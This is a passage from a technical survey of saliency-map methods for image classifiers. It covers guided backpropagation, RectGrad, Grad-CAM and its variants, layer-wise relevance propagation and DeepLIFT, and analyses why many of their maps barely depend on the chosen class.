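Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) turned this idea into a theorem in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They started with a network that has one convolutional layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. All its weights are random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Because the network is untrained, its maps should show nothing.

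For one patch $y$, let $w_i$ be the $i$-th filter and $V_{i,k}$ the weight that connects its response to the logit of class $k$. With many filters, the guided map of the patch is close to a product of two averages:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(V_{i,k},0)\;w_i\,\mathbb 1[w_i^Ty>0] \;\approx\; \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|} .$$

The second average contains the image. Random filters point in every direction, and the forward ReLU keeps the half that have a positive dot product with the patch. Their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, which leaves only the direction of $y$. The class should affect the first average, but the positive parts of the weights have the same average for every class. Reassembling the patches therefore gives approximately the original photograph, whichever logit was chosen. The match is not perfect even in theory, because the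 formula divides each patch by its length, which evens out the contrast. Nie and colleagues thank Sixt for spotting an error in their proof, but both averages are standard results for Gaussians.

The first average is zero without the backward ReLU, because positive and negative weights cancel, and the second is zero without the forward ReLU. In either case only random fluctuations remain, so the gradient and DeconvNet both produce noise for this network.

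Local connections matter because the number of filters needed grows in proportion to the number of values each one covers. Nie and colleagues estimate that a layer whose filters each cover 3×3 pixels in three colours needs on the order of a thousand filters for a close match. Each unit in a fully connected layer covers the whole photograph, so at 224×224 pixels the same formula requires about 5,600 times as many units.

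DeconvNet has no forward ReLU mask, but max-pooling can act as a rough substitute. A pooling layer passes on the largest value in each block, and the backward pass returns the signal only to the unit that held it. That unit was probably active, so DeconvNet, like guided backpropagation, adds filters that respond positively to the image patch. Unlike a ReLU mask, pooling also blocks active units that did not hold the largest value in their block. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet's maps.

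Nie and colleagues extend the argument to deep random networks, where the signals that reach the first layer are again roughly Gaussian with mean zero. Training changes the result more than depth does. Trained filters no longer point in every direction, and many in the first layer detect edges, so a patch of plain wall may activate nothing and disappear from the map. The map then recovers only part of the image, but it still hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues argue that this is because every unit in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16 gives nearly the same picture when its signal travels back to the pixels. The map is a positively weighted average of these pictures, and the class only determines the weights, so changing the class barely changes the map.

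This last step is much weaker than the theorem. It relies on the observation that the incoming weights of two randomly chosen units have very similar histograms, but two units with the same histogram can have their weights in different places and would then respond to different features. The claim about trained networks therefore rests mostly on experiments.

### What the experiments found

In a convolutional network with random weights and 256 filters, guided backpropagation was the only one of the three methods to produce a recognisable picture of a tabby cat. Adding a max-pooling layer made DeconvNet's map recognisable too. In a fully connected network, all three methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, guided backpropagation gave a worse picture in the fully connected network than in a convolutional network with 64 filters.

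Nie and colleagues then chose two random logits for each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the distance between the maps for those logits. In a trained VGG-16, the gradient's maps were much further apart than the other two methods' maps. The same was true in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the gradient is pure noise, so a large distance doesn't show that a map contains useful class information. The other two methods' small distances are more informative, because they show that the choice of logit barely affects the map.

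Another experiment altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the other two maps hardly did.

One experiment loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the rest random. Guided backpropagation removed more of the background as more convolutional layers received trained weights. Once all the convolutional layers had them, training the fully connected layers made almost no difference. The maps therefore depend on what the convolutional layers have learned, so the method is more than an edge detector. But in VGG-16 the weights that distinguish a cat from a dog are in the last fully connected layer, and they have almost no effect on the map. This also weakens the inference that Grün and colleagues drew from their four networks, since sharper maps may only mean that the convolutional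 layers filter out more background.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year with their weight-randomisation test. In their main experiment, they randomised the weights of an Inception v3 network in 17 blocks, starting at the output. They reported that the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed but the guided backpropagation maps did not change at all, even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. In a medical example, guided backpropagation maps of a hand X-ray looked virtually the same for a network trained to estimate bone age and for one with completely random weights.

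They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the labels were now unrelated to its shape.

The claim that the map did not change at all was wrong. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper had asked whether the implementation was correct and noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps. Sixt and colleagues later got different maps and confirmed that a bug had kept both methods' maps from changing when the early layers were randomised. In an erratum, Adebayo and colleagues say that guided backpropagation is invariant to the weights of the higher layers but that randomising the lower layers distorts the map.

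The bug matters little for class separation, because the class weights are at the top of the network. The corrected result also fits better with Nie and colleagues' results on partly trained networks, in which the early layers had the most influence. Sixt and colleagues confirmed the main finding with their own code on VGG-16, where randomising the last layer did not change the guided backpropagation map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods using the unmodified gradient do respond to randomised weights.

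Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Guided backpropagation fails it, yet it clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients when they blurred parts of the image and checked whether the maps predicted the effect on the output. They give two reasons why the results disagree. First, noise lowers SSIM, the usual similarity index, just as it lowers the correlation between the maps for two classes, so a noisy method looks very sensitive to the weights. Second, randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a stretch of lake, no correct map should highlight the lake before or after randomisation, so the two maps should be somewhat similar.

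Both objections are sound, but neither shows that guided backpropagation is class-specific. Noise can't explain a similarity close to 1, even though it can explain why a bad method passes. A map of everything the convolutional layers respond to could do well in a blurring test on photographs of a single main object, which hide the method's failure to distinguish classes.

### RectGrad

Kim and colleagues designed RectGrad in 2019 to keep the sharpness of guided backpropagation and make the map depend on the class again. It passes a signal through a unit only if the unit's activation $a$ times the signal exceeds a threshold:

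$$\mathbb 1[a R > \tau]\,R .$$

The threshold $\tau$ is a percentile of these products within each layer, and Kim and colleagues used the 98th in their comparisons. Finally, the method multiplies the result by the pixel values and keeps only the positive scores. With $\tau = 0$, RectGrad equals guided backpropagation multiplied by the image. Because most activations are zero, the maps for a butterfly image hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles. Above the 95th, only the spots on its wings remained.

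RectGrad removed a lot of noise. On CIFAR-10 it put less weight on the background than the other methods did. Kim and colleagues also replaced each method's lowest-ranked pixels with a constant, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. On this test, where lower is better, RectGrad scored 0.338, guided backpropagation 0.427 and a random ranking 0.444.

The evidence that RectGrad separates classes was weaker. They argued that Nie and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because the products of activation and signal aren't Gaussian and the threshold varies between layers. That removes one reason to expect RectGrad to fail, but it doesn't show that it works. They also repeated the test with imperceptibly altered images and found that RectGrad's maps usually changed along with the predicted class, although in some examples no method's map changed much. But altering the images also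 changes the activations, which RectGrad's threshold depends on directly, so its maps could change even if it ignored the class.

Sixt and colleagues kept the image fixed and changed only the logit or the weights. RectGrad, at the recommended 98th percentile, failed along with guided backpropagation because its maps did not depend on the later layers. Their similarity scores may exaggerate the failure a little, since RectGrad leaves most of the map empty and SSIM gives two empty patches the maximum score of 1. But they also replaced the class signal with two sets of random numbers and found that the backward signals became nearly parallel as they moved toward the input, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, which is hard to attribute to empty patches. They add that the backward ReLU fails in a different way from layer-wise relevance propagation, whose backward matrices lose the class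 even without a backward ReLU.

RectGrad's last step causes another problem, because multiplying by the image hides black pixels, as it does in Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. In *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, Brocki and Chung (2020) put black squares on half of 4,000 photographs and trained a network to detect them with 99.8% accuracy. RectGrad gave every pixel inside the squares a score of zero, although nothing else in the photographs was relevant. Rescaling the pixel values makes RectGrad hide mid-grey pixels instead, including parts of great grey owls.

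Multiplying by the image also makes it harder to judge whether a map depends on the model. Adebayo and colleagues could still see a bird in Integrated Gradients maps after randomising several blocks, although the signs of the scores almost immediately became unrelated to the originals. Brocki and Chung suggest leaving out the multiplication, which made the black squares visible. None of their tests compares maps for two classes, so they give no reason to think that this restores the maps' dependence on the class.

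### Why the negative signals matter

Suppose the signals from two units near the top of a network produce the two-pixel maps $(10, 9)$ and $(9, 10)$. The first unit raises the cat logit by 1 and lowers the dog logit by 1, and the second does the reverse. If we keep the negative signals, the cat map is $(10, 9) - (9, 10) = (1, -1)$ and the dog map is $(-1, 1)$. If we drop them, the cat map is $(10, 9)$ and the dog map is $(9, 10)$, which would look almost identical when drawn as heatmaps.

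The two units' maps are mostly the same, and only subtraction removes what they share. Guided backpropagation and RectGrad discard negative signals at every ReLU, before they can cancel positive ones, so this step can remove class information along with the noise. Grad-CAM also discards negative values, but only once, after adding the positive and negative contributions.

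## Grad-CAM: class separation from the last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM skips most of the backward pass by computing the gradient only as far as the last convolutional layer, and it draws its map on that layer's grid. A VGG-16 has two ReLUs between that grid and the logit, and a ResNet has none, so the class signal has little chance to fade. Selvaraju and colleagues developed the method as an extension of class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015).

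### From CAM to Grad-CAM

CAM requires a network that ends in global average pooling. This step replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with its average, and one linear layer then turns the averages into logits. Let $F^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the additive constant, the logit is

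$$S_c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}F^k_{ij}=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k F^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the CAM value of one cell. The two sides differ only in the order of the sums, so the map's cells average exactly to the logit $S_c$.

VGG networks have no such weights, because three fully connected layers follow the convolutions. Selvaraju and colleagues report that a VGG-16 rebuilt and retrained to suit CAM had a classification error of 33.4%, against 30.4% for the original. Grad-CAM leaves the network alone and uses each channel's average gradient as its weight:

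$$\alpha^c_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha^c_kF^k\Big).$$

In a network with global average pooling, the gradient in every cell of channel $k$ is $w^c_k/Z$, so Grad-CAM's weights are CAM's weights divided by $Z$. After rescaling, the two maps differ only in the negative values, which Grad-CAM removes.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat at the top left and a dog at the bottom right, with some of each at the top right. The last layer has two channels on a 2×2 grid, one for cat faces and one for dog faces:

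$$F^1=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad F^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the weights be $(2,-1)$ for the cat and $(-1,3)$ for the dog. The CAM maps are

$$2F^1-F^2=\begin{pmatrix}6&1\\0&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad -F^1+3F^2=\begin{pmatrix}-3&2\\0&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their cells average to 1 and 2, the two logits. Grad-CAM divides every cell by 4 and sets the negative ones to zero. This leaves a cat map that peaks at the top left and a dog map that peaks at the bottom right.

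If the negative weights were replaced by their absolute values, the cat map would be $2F^1+F^2$, which also marks the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues took absolute values of the gradients and measured how often a box around the salient region failed to match the annotated object in ImageNet. The error fell slightly, from 59.7% to 58.2%. Using guided backpropagation's ReLU rule also lowered it, to 59.1%, although the maps became visibly worse at separating classes. The error can fall even when class separation worsens because most ImageNet photographs contain only one class. Leaving out the final ReLU raised the error to 75.0%.

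### Why the last layer separates classes

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because it has the most abstract features of any layer that still has a spatial grid. Using this layer also avoids a problem with the input gradient, $A(x)w_c$ in the earlier formula, where the matrix $A(x)$ shrinks the difference between cat and dog. In a ResNet, Grad-CAM uses the class weights $w_c$ directly.

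This works only if different channels respond to different classes. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of each layer of a VGG16 and a ResNet-50, and found that its accuracy generally rose with depth. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) applied the final linear layer of five ImageNet classifiers to each cell separately. In about 94% of images, the correct class scored highest in at least one cell on the object. The classifiers themselves were right on 78% to 85% of images, since averaging across cells can obscure a small object.

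One correct cell is a lenient standard. In the ResNet-50, only 34% of the cells on the object ranked the correct class first, though that is far above chance with 1,000 classes. Karjauv also trained networks on images of three to five shapes with only one shape labeled. The networks could do little better than guess which shape the label referred to, but cells on the shapes identified a visible class correctly up to 94% of the time. So a network can learn to keep classes in separate cells even when each training image has a single label.

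Similar classes probably share many channels, which may be why Williamson and colleagues found in 2025 that Grad-CAM's maps for a network's top two classes often overlap.

Grad-CAM can also produce a clear map for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that a VGG-16 was more than 99.99% certain it showed an airliner. Grad-CAM still highlighted the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". They present this as robustness, which is fair, but the maps don't explain why the network predicted an airliner. Rescaling each map to the same range hides how strong the evidence is. They therefore used a version of the pointing game in which a method could reject a class if the highest value in its map was too low. Grad-CAM scored 70.6%, against 60.3% for contrastive excitation backpropagation.

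### What the map leaves out

Grad-CAM's grid is 14×14 for a VGG-16 and 7×7 for a ResNet-50. For the ResNet-50, software stretches 49 numbers over 50,176 pixels. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, still describe these grid sizes as typical and note that the enlargement adds artifacts and obscures detail. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM as a starting point for outlining objects, it missed thin parts of bicycles, and they suspected that the coarse grid was the cause.

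A coarse map is enough for some purposes, such as finding bias in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Its accuracy on a balanced test set was 82%. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, accuracy rose to 90%.

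The lack of coverage is harder to work around. In a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM explains one layer out of 50 but not how the other 49 built the features, so the evidence behind a bright cell may lie elsewhere in the image. Karjauv tested something close to this by hiding the object. In Swin, a type of vision transformer, the object's class ranked first in at least one background cell in 89% of the original images, but in only 36% once the object was hidden. Many background cells had evidently got their evidence from the object. The drop was much smaller in the ResNet-50, from 35% to 29%, so the position of a bright cell is probably more trustworthy there.

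### Why Grad-CAM fails at earlier layers

Earlier layers have finer grids, often 56×56. Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps from earlier layers of AlexNet (an older convolutional network) and VGG-16 and found that the maps became progressively worse the earlier the layer. They attributed this to the earlier layers' small receptive fields and local features.

Rebuffi and colleagues traced the problem to the averaging step. Let $f_u$ be the list of activations at location $u$, one per channel, and $g^c_u$ the list of gradients there. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's value at $u$ is

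$$\bar g^{\,c}\cdot f_u ,$$

where $\bar g^{\,c}$ is the average gradient over all locations. Every location gets the same weights, whatever it shows. If the cat and the dog activate the same channels, no choice of weights can separate them.

An early layer with a single channel for edges makes this clear. Suppose it responds equally to both animals, and the gradients of the two logits are as follows:

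$$F=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^{\text{cat}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^{\text{dog}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average gradients are 0.25 and 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies $F$ by one of these averages for each class, so the two maps are identical after rescaling. The individual gradients do separate the classes, because the layers above distinguish the cat's edges from the dog's. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 6 for the cat and −3 for the dog in the cat map, and −3 for the cat and 9 for the dog in the dog map.

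In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% on all images and 82.3% on the difficult subset when applied to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. Always choosing the centre of the image scored 69.6% and 42.4%. Grad-CAM scored lower than this baseline at most of the earlier layers that Rebuffi and colleagues tested, so a user who moves to an earlier layer for a sharper map may get one that locates objects less accurately than choosing the centre.

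In *Relevance-CAM*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) argue instead that the channels of earlier layers carry class information, but that gradients are too noisy by the time they reach those layers to pick out the right channels. Their method keeps one weight per channel but replaces the gradient with relevance, a score passed backward through the network under different rules. They also compared it with Score-CAM, which weights each channel by masking the image with that channel's feature map and rerunning the network.

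The table gives the average drop, the percentage by which the predicted class's probability falls when only the most salient half of the image remains visible. A lower drop is better.

| Method | ResNet-50, second of four stages | ResNet-50, last stage | VGG16, third pooling layer | VGG16, last pooling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.91 | 23.13 | 85.43 | 23.15 |
| Score-CAM | 56.59 | 21.89 | 76.11 | 21.22 |
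| Relevance-CAM | 39.02 | 21.53 | 72.25 | 22.42 |

At the last layer, the source of the weights hardly affects class separation. In earlier layers of the ResNet-50, better weights recover much of the separation that Grad-CAM loses, so the channels there must already be somewhat class-selective. In earlier layers of the VGG16, even the best weights lose most of the separation. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) also found that one weight per channel can extract useful information from shallow layers once the noise is reduced.

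The two explanations are compatible. Rebuffi and colleagues identify a limit on any method with one weight per channel, and Lee and colleagues show that in some networks Grad-CAM falls well short of that limit. But average drop is weak evidence. Domeniconi and colleagues built a dataset of simple shapes on cluttered backgrounds, where the correct map is known, and found that a version of average drop tracked map quality worse than any other measure they tried. Average drop also doesn't test class separation. To demonstrate separation, Lee and colleagues show an image of a zebra and an elephant, which Relevance-CAM tells apart even at the first stage of a ResNet-50. Their method also subtracts relevance for the other classes, and that step may account for much of the separation.

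### Changing the weights within one layer

If averaging the gradient loses the class signal, an obvious repair is to stop averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, and LayerCAM does the same after removing negative gradients. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the two side by side. With $G^k$ for the gradients of the chosen logit in channel $k$,

$$\text{HiResCAM}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k G^k\odot F^k\Big),\qquad \text{LayerCAM}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\max(0,G^k)\odot F^k\Big),$$

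where $\odot$ multiplies matching cells. Rebuffi and colleagues had already tested HiResCAM's rule, without the final ReLU, under the name "linear approximation". In their example pictures it worked throughout a VGG16, which supports their explanation of Grad-CAM's failure.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proves that if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the HiResCAM values at that layer, before the ReLU, add up to the logit, apart from a constant. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee and can highlight cells that lowered the score. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made a network appear to detect lung abnormalities from the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

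The proof does not cover earlier layers or networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG. In a standard ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM are identical at the last convolutional layer, because global average pooling makes the gradient the same in every cell. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without this pooling. Someone using an ordinary ResNet gains nothing from switching to HiResCAM unless they also move to an earlier layer.

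On the modified networks, Grad-CAM's maps matched the outlines of objects slightly better than HiResCAM's, with an average overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet. Crowd workers also judged Grad-CAM's highlights larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin take this as a warning about such tests, because a correct map may highlight something outside the object, as with the sink and its tap. Their argument is good, and it also weakens much of the evidence for Grad-CAM.

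Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed *LayerCAM* to produce finer maps for locating and outlining objects, and tested it on those tasks. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) says LayerCAM is usable at shallow layers, where most CAM methods fail, because it weights each location separately. A possible weakness is that LayerCAM ignores negative gradients. Suppose a cell on the dog has activations of 2 for fur and 3 for a snout, and the cat logit's gradients there are 1 and −2. HiResCAM computes $2-6=-4$ and leaves the cell blank, whereas LayerCAM drops the −6 and gives the cell a value of 2, so the dog appears faintly in the cat map.

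Fahim, Saqib and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Gradient Weight's Influence over Saliency Map Estimation*, also attribute traces of other classes to averaging. They multiply every feature map by a HiResCAM map before applying Grad-CAM's weights. On a ResNet-50, their pointing-game score was 0.59, against 0.34 for Grad-CAM. The new weighting probably doesn't explain this gain, because the HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps are identical at that network's last layer. Their formula therefore just squares Grad-CAM's values, which leaves the highest point in the same place. The improvement more likely comes from another step, such as how they enlarge the map.

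Averaging does suppress noise. *Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) keeps this averaging but computes the gradient differently. It averages the gradient over slightly altered images and over points between the image and baselines drawn from real data, much as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients do. On a VGG-16, this lowered infidelity, the mismatch between a map's predictions and the actual effect of changing the image, from 8.12 to 4.99. HiResCAM scored 5.73 and LayerCAM 7.22. But Expected Grad-CAM still gives every location the same channel weights, so the limit that Rebuffi and colleagues identified fully applies to it.

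The same comparison suggests that HiResCAM's separate weights make its maps less stable. On a measure of how much a map can change when the image changes slightly, it scored 1.00, against 0.27 for Grad-CAM and 0.19 for LayerCAM. But two other methods also scored 1.00, and they have identical results on seven of the eight measures even though they compute their weights quite differently from each other, so those figures may contain an error.

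None of these comparisons measures how much the map changes with the class, which was the reason for removing the average.

### Guided Grad-CAM

To address the coarse grid, Selvaraju and colleagues proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the result shows a sharp cat with clear stripes and no dog, and they describe the stripes as important for predicting that kind of cat.

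That conclusion doesn't follow from the picture. Let $U^c$ be the enlarged Grad-CAM map and $B$ the guided backpropagation map, which is nearly the same for every class. Wherever the values aren't zero,

$$\frac{U^{\text{cat}}\,B}{U^{\text{dog}}\,B}=\frac{U^{\text{cat}}}{U^{\text{dog}}} .$$

The fine detail cancels out between the cat map and the dog map, so all the information that distinguishes them is as coarse as Grad-CAM's grid. The stripes appear because the convolutional layers respond to them and because they lie in cells that matter for "tiger cat". They would look the same in a map for any other class that highlighted those cells.

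Selvaraju and colleagues tested class separation by showing crowd workers maps for images containing two kinds of object and asking which kind each map depicted. Workers were right 44.4% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.2% with Guided Grad-CAM. That is a modest success if workers could choose only between the two objects, since guessing would then have scored about 50%. Multiplying DeconvNet's maps by Grad-CAM raised accuracy from 53.3% to the same 61.2%, which is consistent with the coarse map supplying the class information.

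The Grad-CAM paper also compares its maps with occlusion maps, which record how much the class score falls when a patch of the image is covered. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM's added detail made almost no difference, but occlusion maps are too coarse for fine detail to improve the match.

Guided Grad-CAM can still help researchers choose what to test. To test whether the stripes matter, they could blur only the stripes and check whether the "tiger cat" logit falls more than the logits for other kinds of cat.

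## Layer-wise relevance propagation: why the class signal fades on the way to the input

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, covers every layer of the network but replaces the ordinary gradient with a score called relevance. It divides the value of one logit among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and so on until every pixel has a score. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016), positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it.

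Researchers have proposed many rules for dividing the relevance. Some keep the class signal but give noisy maps, while others give clean maps that are almost the same for the cat and the dog.

### Dividing up a logit

Let $x_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to unit $j$ in the next layer, so that unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ to unit $j$. The most basic rule in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) divides each unit's relevance in proportion to these contributions:

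$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j .$$

The fractions for each unit $j$ add up to 1, so the total relevance in every layer equals the logit if we ignore additive constants (LRP's conservation rule).

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 2, 1 and −2. They add up to 1, so its inputs get relevances of 2, 1 and −2. If the last contribution were −2.9, the sum would be 0.1 and the inputs would get 20, 10 and −29. The total is still 1, but a modest change in one contribution has made the scores about ten times larger. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, consider such divisions by small numbers the main drawback of existing rules, and propose a rule that mostly avoids them but conserves relevance only up to a constant factor. An older remedy, the ε rule, adds a small constant to the denominator, which also breaks exact conservation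 (*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, 2026).

The small denominators cancel, however, if every layer of a ReLU network uses the basic rule. Suppose the relevance of each active unit $j$ is its activation times its gradient, $R_j=z_jg_j$, where $z_j=\sum_k z_{kj}$. Then

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,z_jg_j=x_i\sum_j w_{ij}g_j=x_ig_i ,$$

so the same is true one layer down, and eventually at the pixels. The basic rule therefore gives the gradient multiplied by the image. It keeps whatever class information the gradient has, along with the gradient's noise.

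### The positive rule

A popular alternative uses only the positive contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{\max(0,z_{ij})}{\sum_k\max(0,z_{kj})}\,R_j .$$

In the example, the three inputs now get 2/3, 1/3 and 0, whether the last contribution is −2 or −2.9. The maps are much cleaner as a result.

This rule is called LRP-α1β0. Deep Taylor decomposition uses it for layers that follow a ReLU, and Zhang and colleagues used it in excitation backpropagation. When Rebuffi and colleagues tested excitation backpropagation, its maps for a network's most and least likely classes had a correlation close to 1.

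For a given image, the rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix $Z_l^+$. Column $j$ of this matrix lists the fractions of unit $j$'s relevance that go to each unit below it. The map for class $c$ is

$$R^{(0)}=Z_1^+Z_2^+\cdots Z_n^+\,e_c\,S_c .$$

As in the gradient formula, $e_c$ selects the class. But every entry in these matrices is zero or positive, and Sixt and colleagues proved that this can make the choice of class almost irrelevant.

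### Why every class ends in the same direction

Consider a network that tracks only the relevance of two regions, one containing the cat and the other the dog. At every layer, each region keeps 70% of its relevance and passes 30% to the other:

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cat's relevance starts at $(1,0)$ and the dog's at $(0,1)$.

| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Gap in the first region |
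|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) | 0.16 |
| 3 | (0.532, 0.468) | (0.468, 0.532) | 0.064 |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.010 |

The matrix leaves $(1,1)$ unchanged but multiplies $(1,-1)$ by 0.4. The part the two maps share therefore stays the same, while the difference between them shrinks by 60% per layer. After 13 layers, the number of convolutional layers in a VGG-16, the difference would be about 0.000007 of its original size.

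Sixt and colleagues' theorem extends this to long chains of different non-negative matrices. Their product tends towards a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $c\gamma^T$ for two fixed vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. Multiplying it by any starting vector $v$ gives

$$c\gamma^Tv=(\gamma^Tv)\,c .$$

The bracket is a single number, so the starting class can change only the overall strength or sign of the map. The sign can flip because the relevance starts at the logit, which may be negative. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which hides differences in strength.

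In the proof, the columns of the first matrix are arrows with no negative coordinates, and together they span a cone. Multiplying by the next matrix produces new columns that are sums of the old ones with non-negative weights, so they lie inside the same cone. The widest angle between the columns can therefore never grow. Sixt and colleagues show that this angle shrinks to zero if the matrices converge to a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles.

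Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if no row is nonzero in both, that is, when the two units pass relevance to entirely different inputs. If the cat's and the dog's regions never exchanged relevance, the gap between the maps would not shrink. A fully connected layer mixes the whole image and meets the theorem's conditions. A layer of 1×1 filters doesn't mix positions, so the directions merge only within each position. A layer of 3×3 filters mixes only neighboring positions, but a few such layers mix most of the image on the 7×7 grid near the end of a ResNet-50.

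The theorem applies to infinitely many layers, so it can't be used to work out how much class information is left after 16. To estimate this, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of a VGG-16, treating each filter as 1×1. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product pointed in the same direction to within the computer's rounding error. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed this convergence only slightly.

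### What happens in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested 200 images on each of three networks: a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared the map for the true class with the map for a random class. The structural similarity between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods, including the positive rule, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. In one VGG-16 example, they scaled the positive rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to the same range and subtracted one from the other. The absolute differences added up to only 0.000371 (the L1 norm).

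To measure where the information disappears, they used the cosine test that RectGrad had failed, which compares two random signals at every layer on the way to the input. Cosine similarity is near 0 for two long random vectors and 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. It rose to at least 0.99 for most of the rules they tested, with the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT as the clear exceptions. The positive rule was among the fastest to converge. Its median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network, so the problem can occur without a very deep network.

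In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity separately at each position. A similarity of 1 everywhere means that the class can't change the pattern within a position but could still make some positions brighter than others. The cosine results alone therefore don't prove that whole maps are identical, so the random-class comparison is also needed.

Some applications may not need the class signal. Sixt and colleagues mention a study that used the positive rule to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They suggest that local, low-level features may be enough there, because the disease affects the whole brain and the scans contain no competing evidence. A photograph of a cat and a dog is harder to explain because it contains evidence for both classes.

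### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, explains the difference between an image's logit and the logit of a reference image, such as a blurred copy. Like the positive rule, it separates positive and negative contributions. But it propagates both, and lets each affect the other. For units that are more active than they are for the reference image, its rule for the positive signal is

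$$r_l^{+}=W_l^{+T}r_{l+1}^{+}+W_l^{-T}r_{l+1}^{-},$$

where $W_l^+$ contains the layer's positive weights and $W_l^-$ its negative ones.

Suppose the positive signal is 1 for both the cat and the dog, while the negative signal is −2 for the cat and −1 for the dog. With a positive weight of 1 and a negative weight of −1, the new positive signals are $1+2=3$ for the cat and $1+1=2$ for the dog. The positive signal now differs between the two classes, whereas before only the negative signal did.

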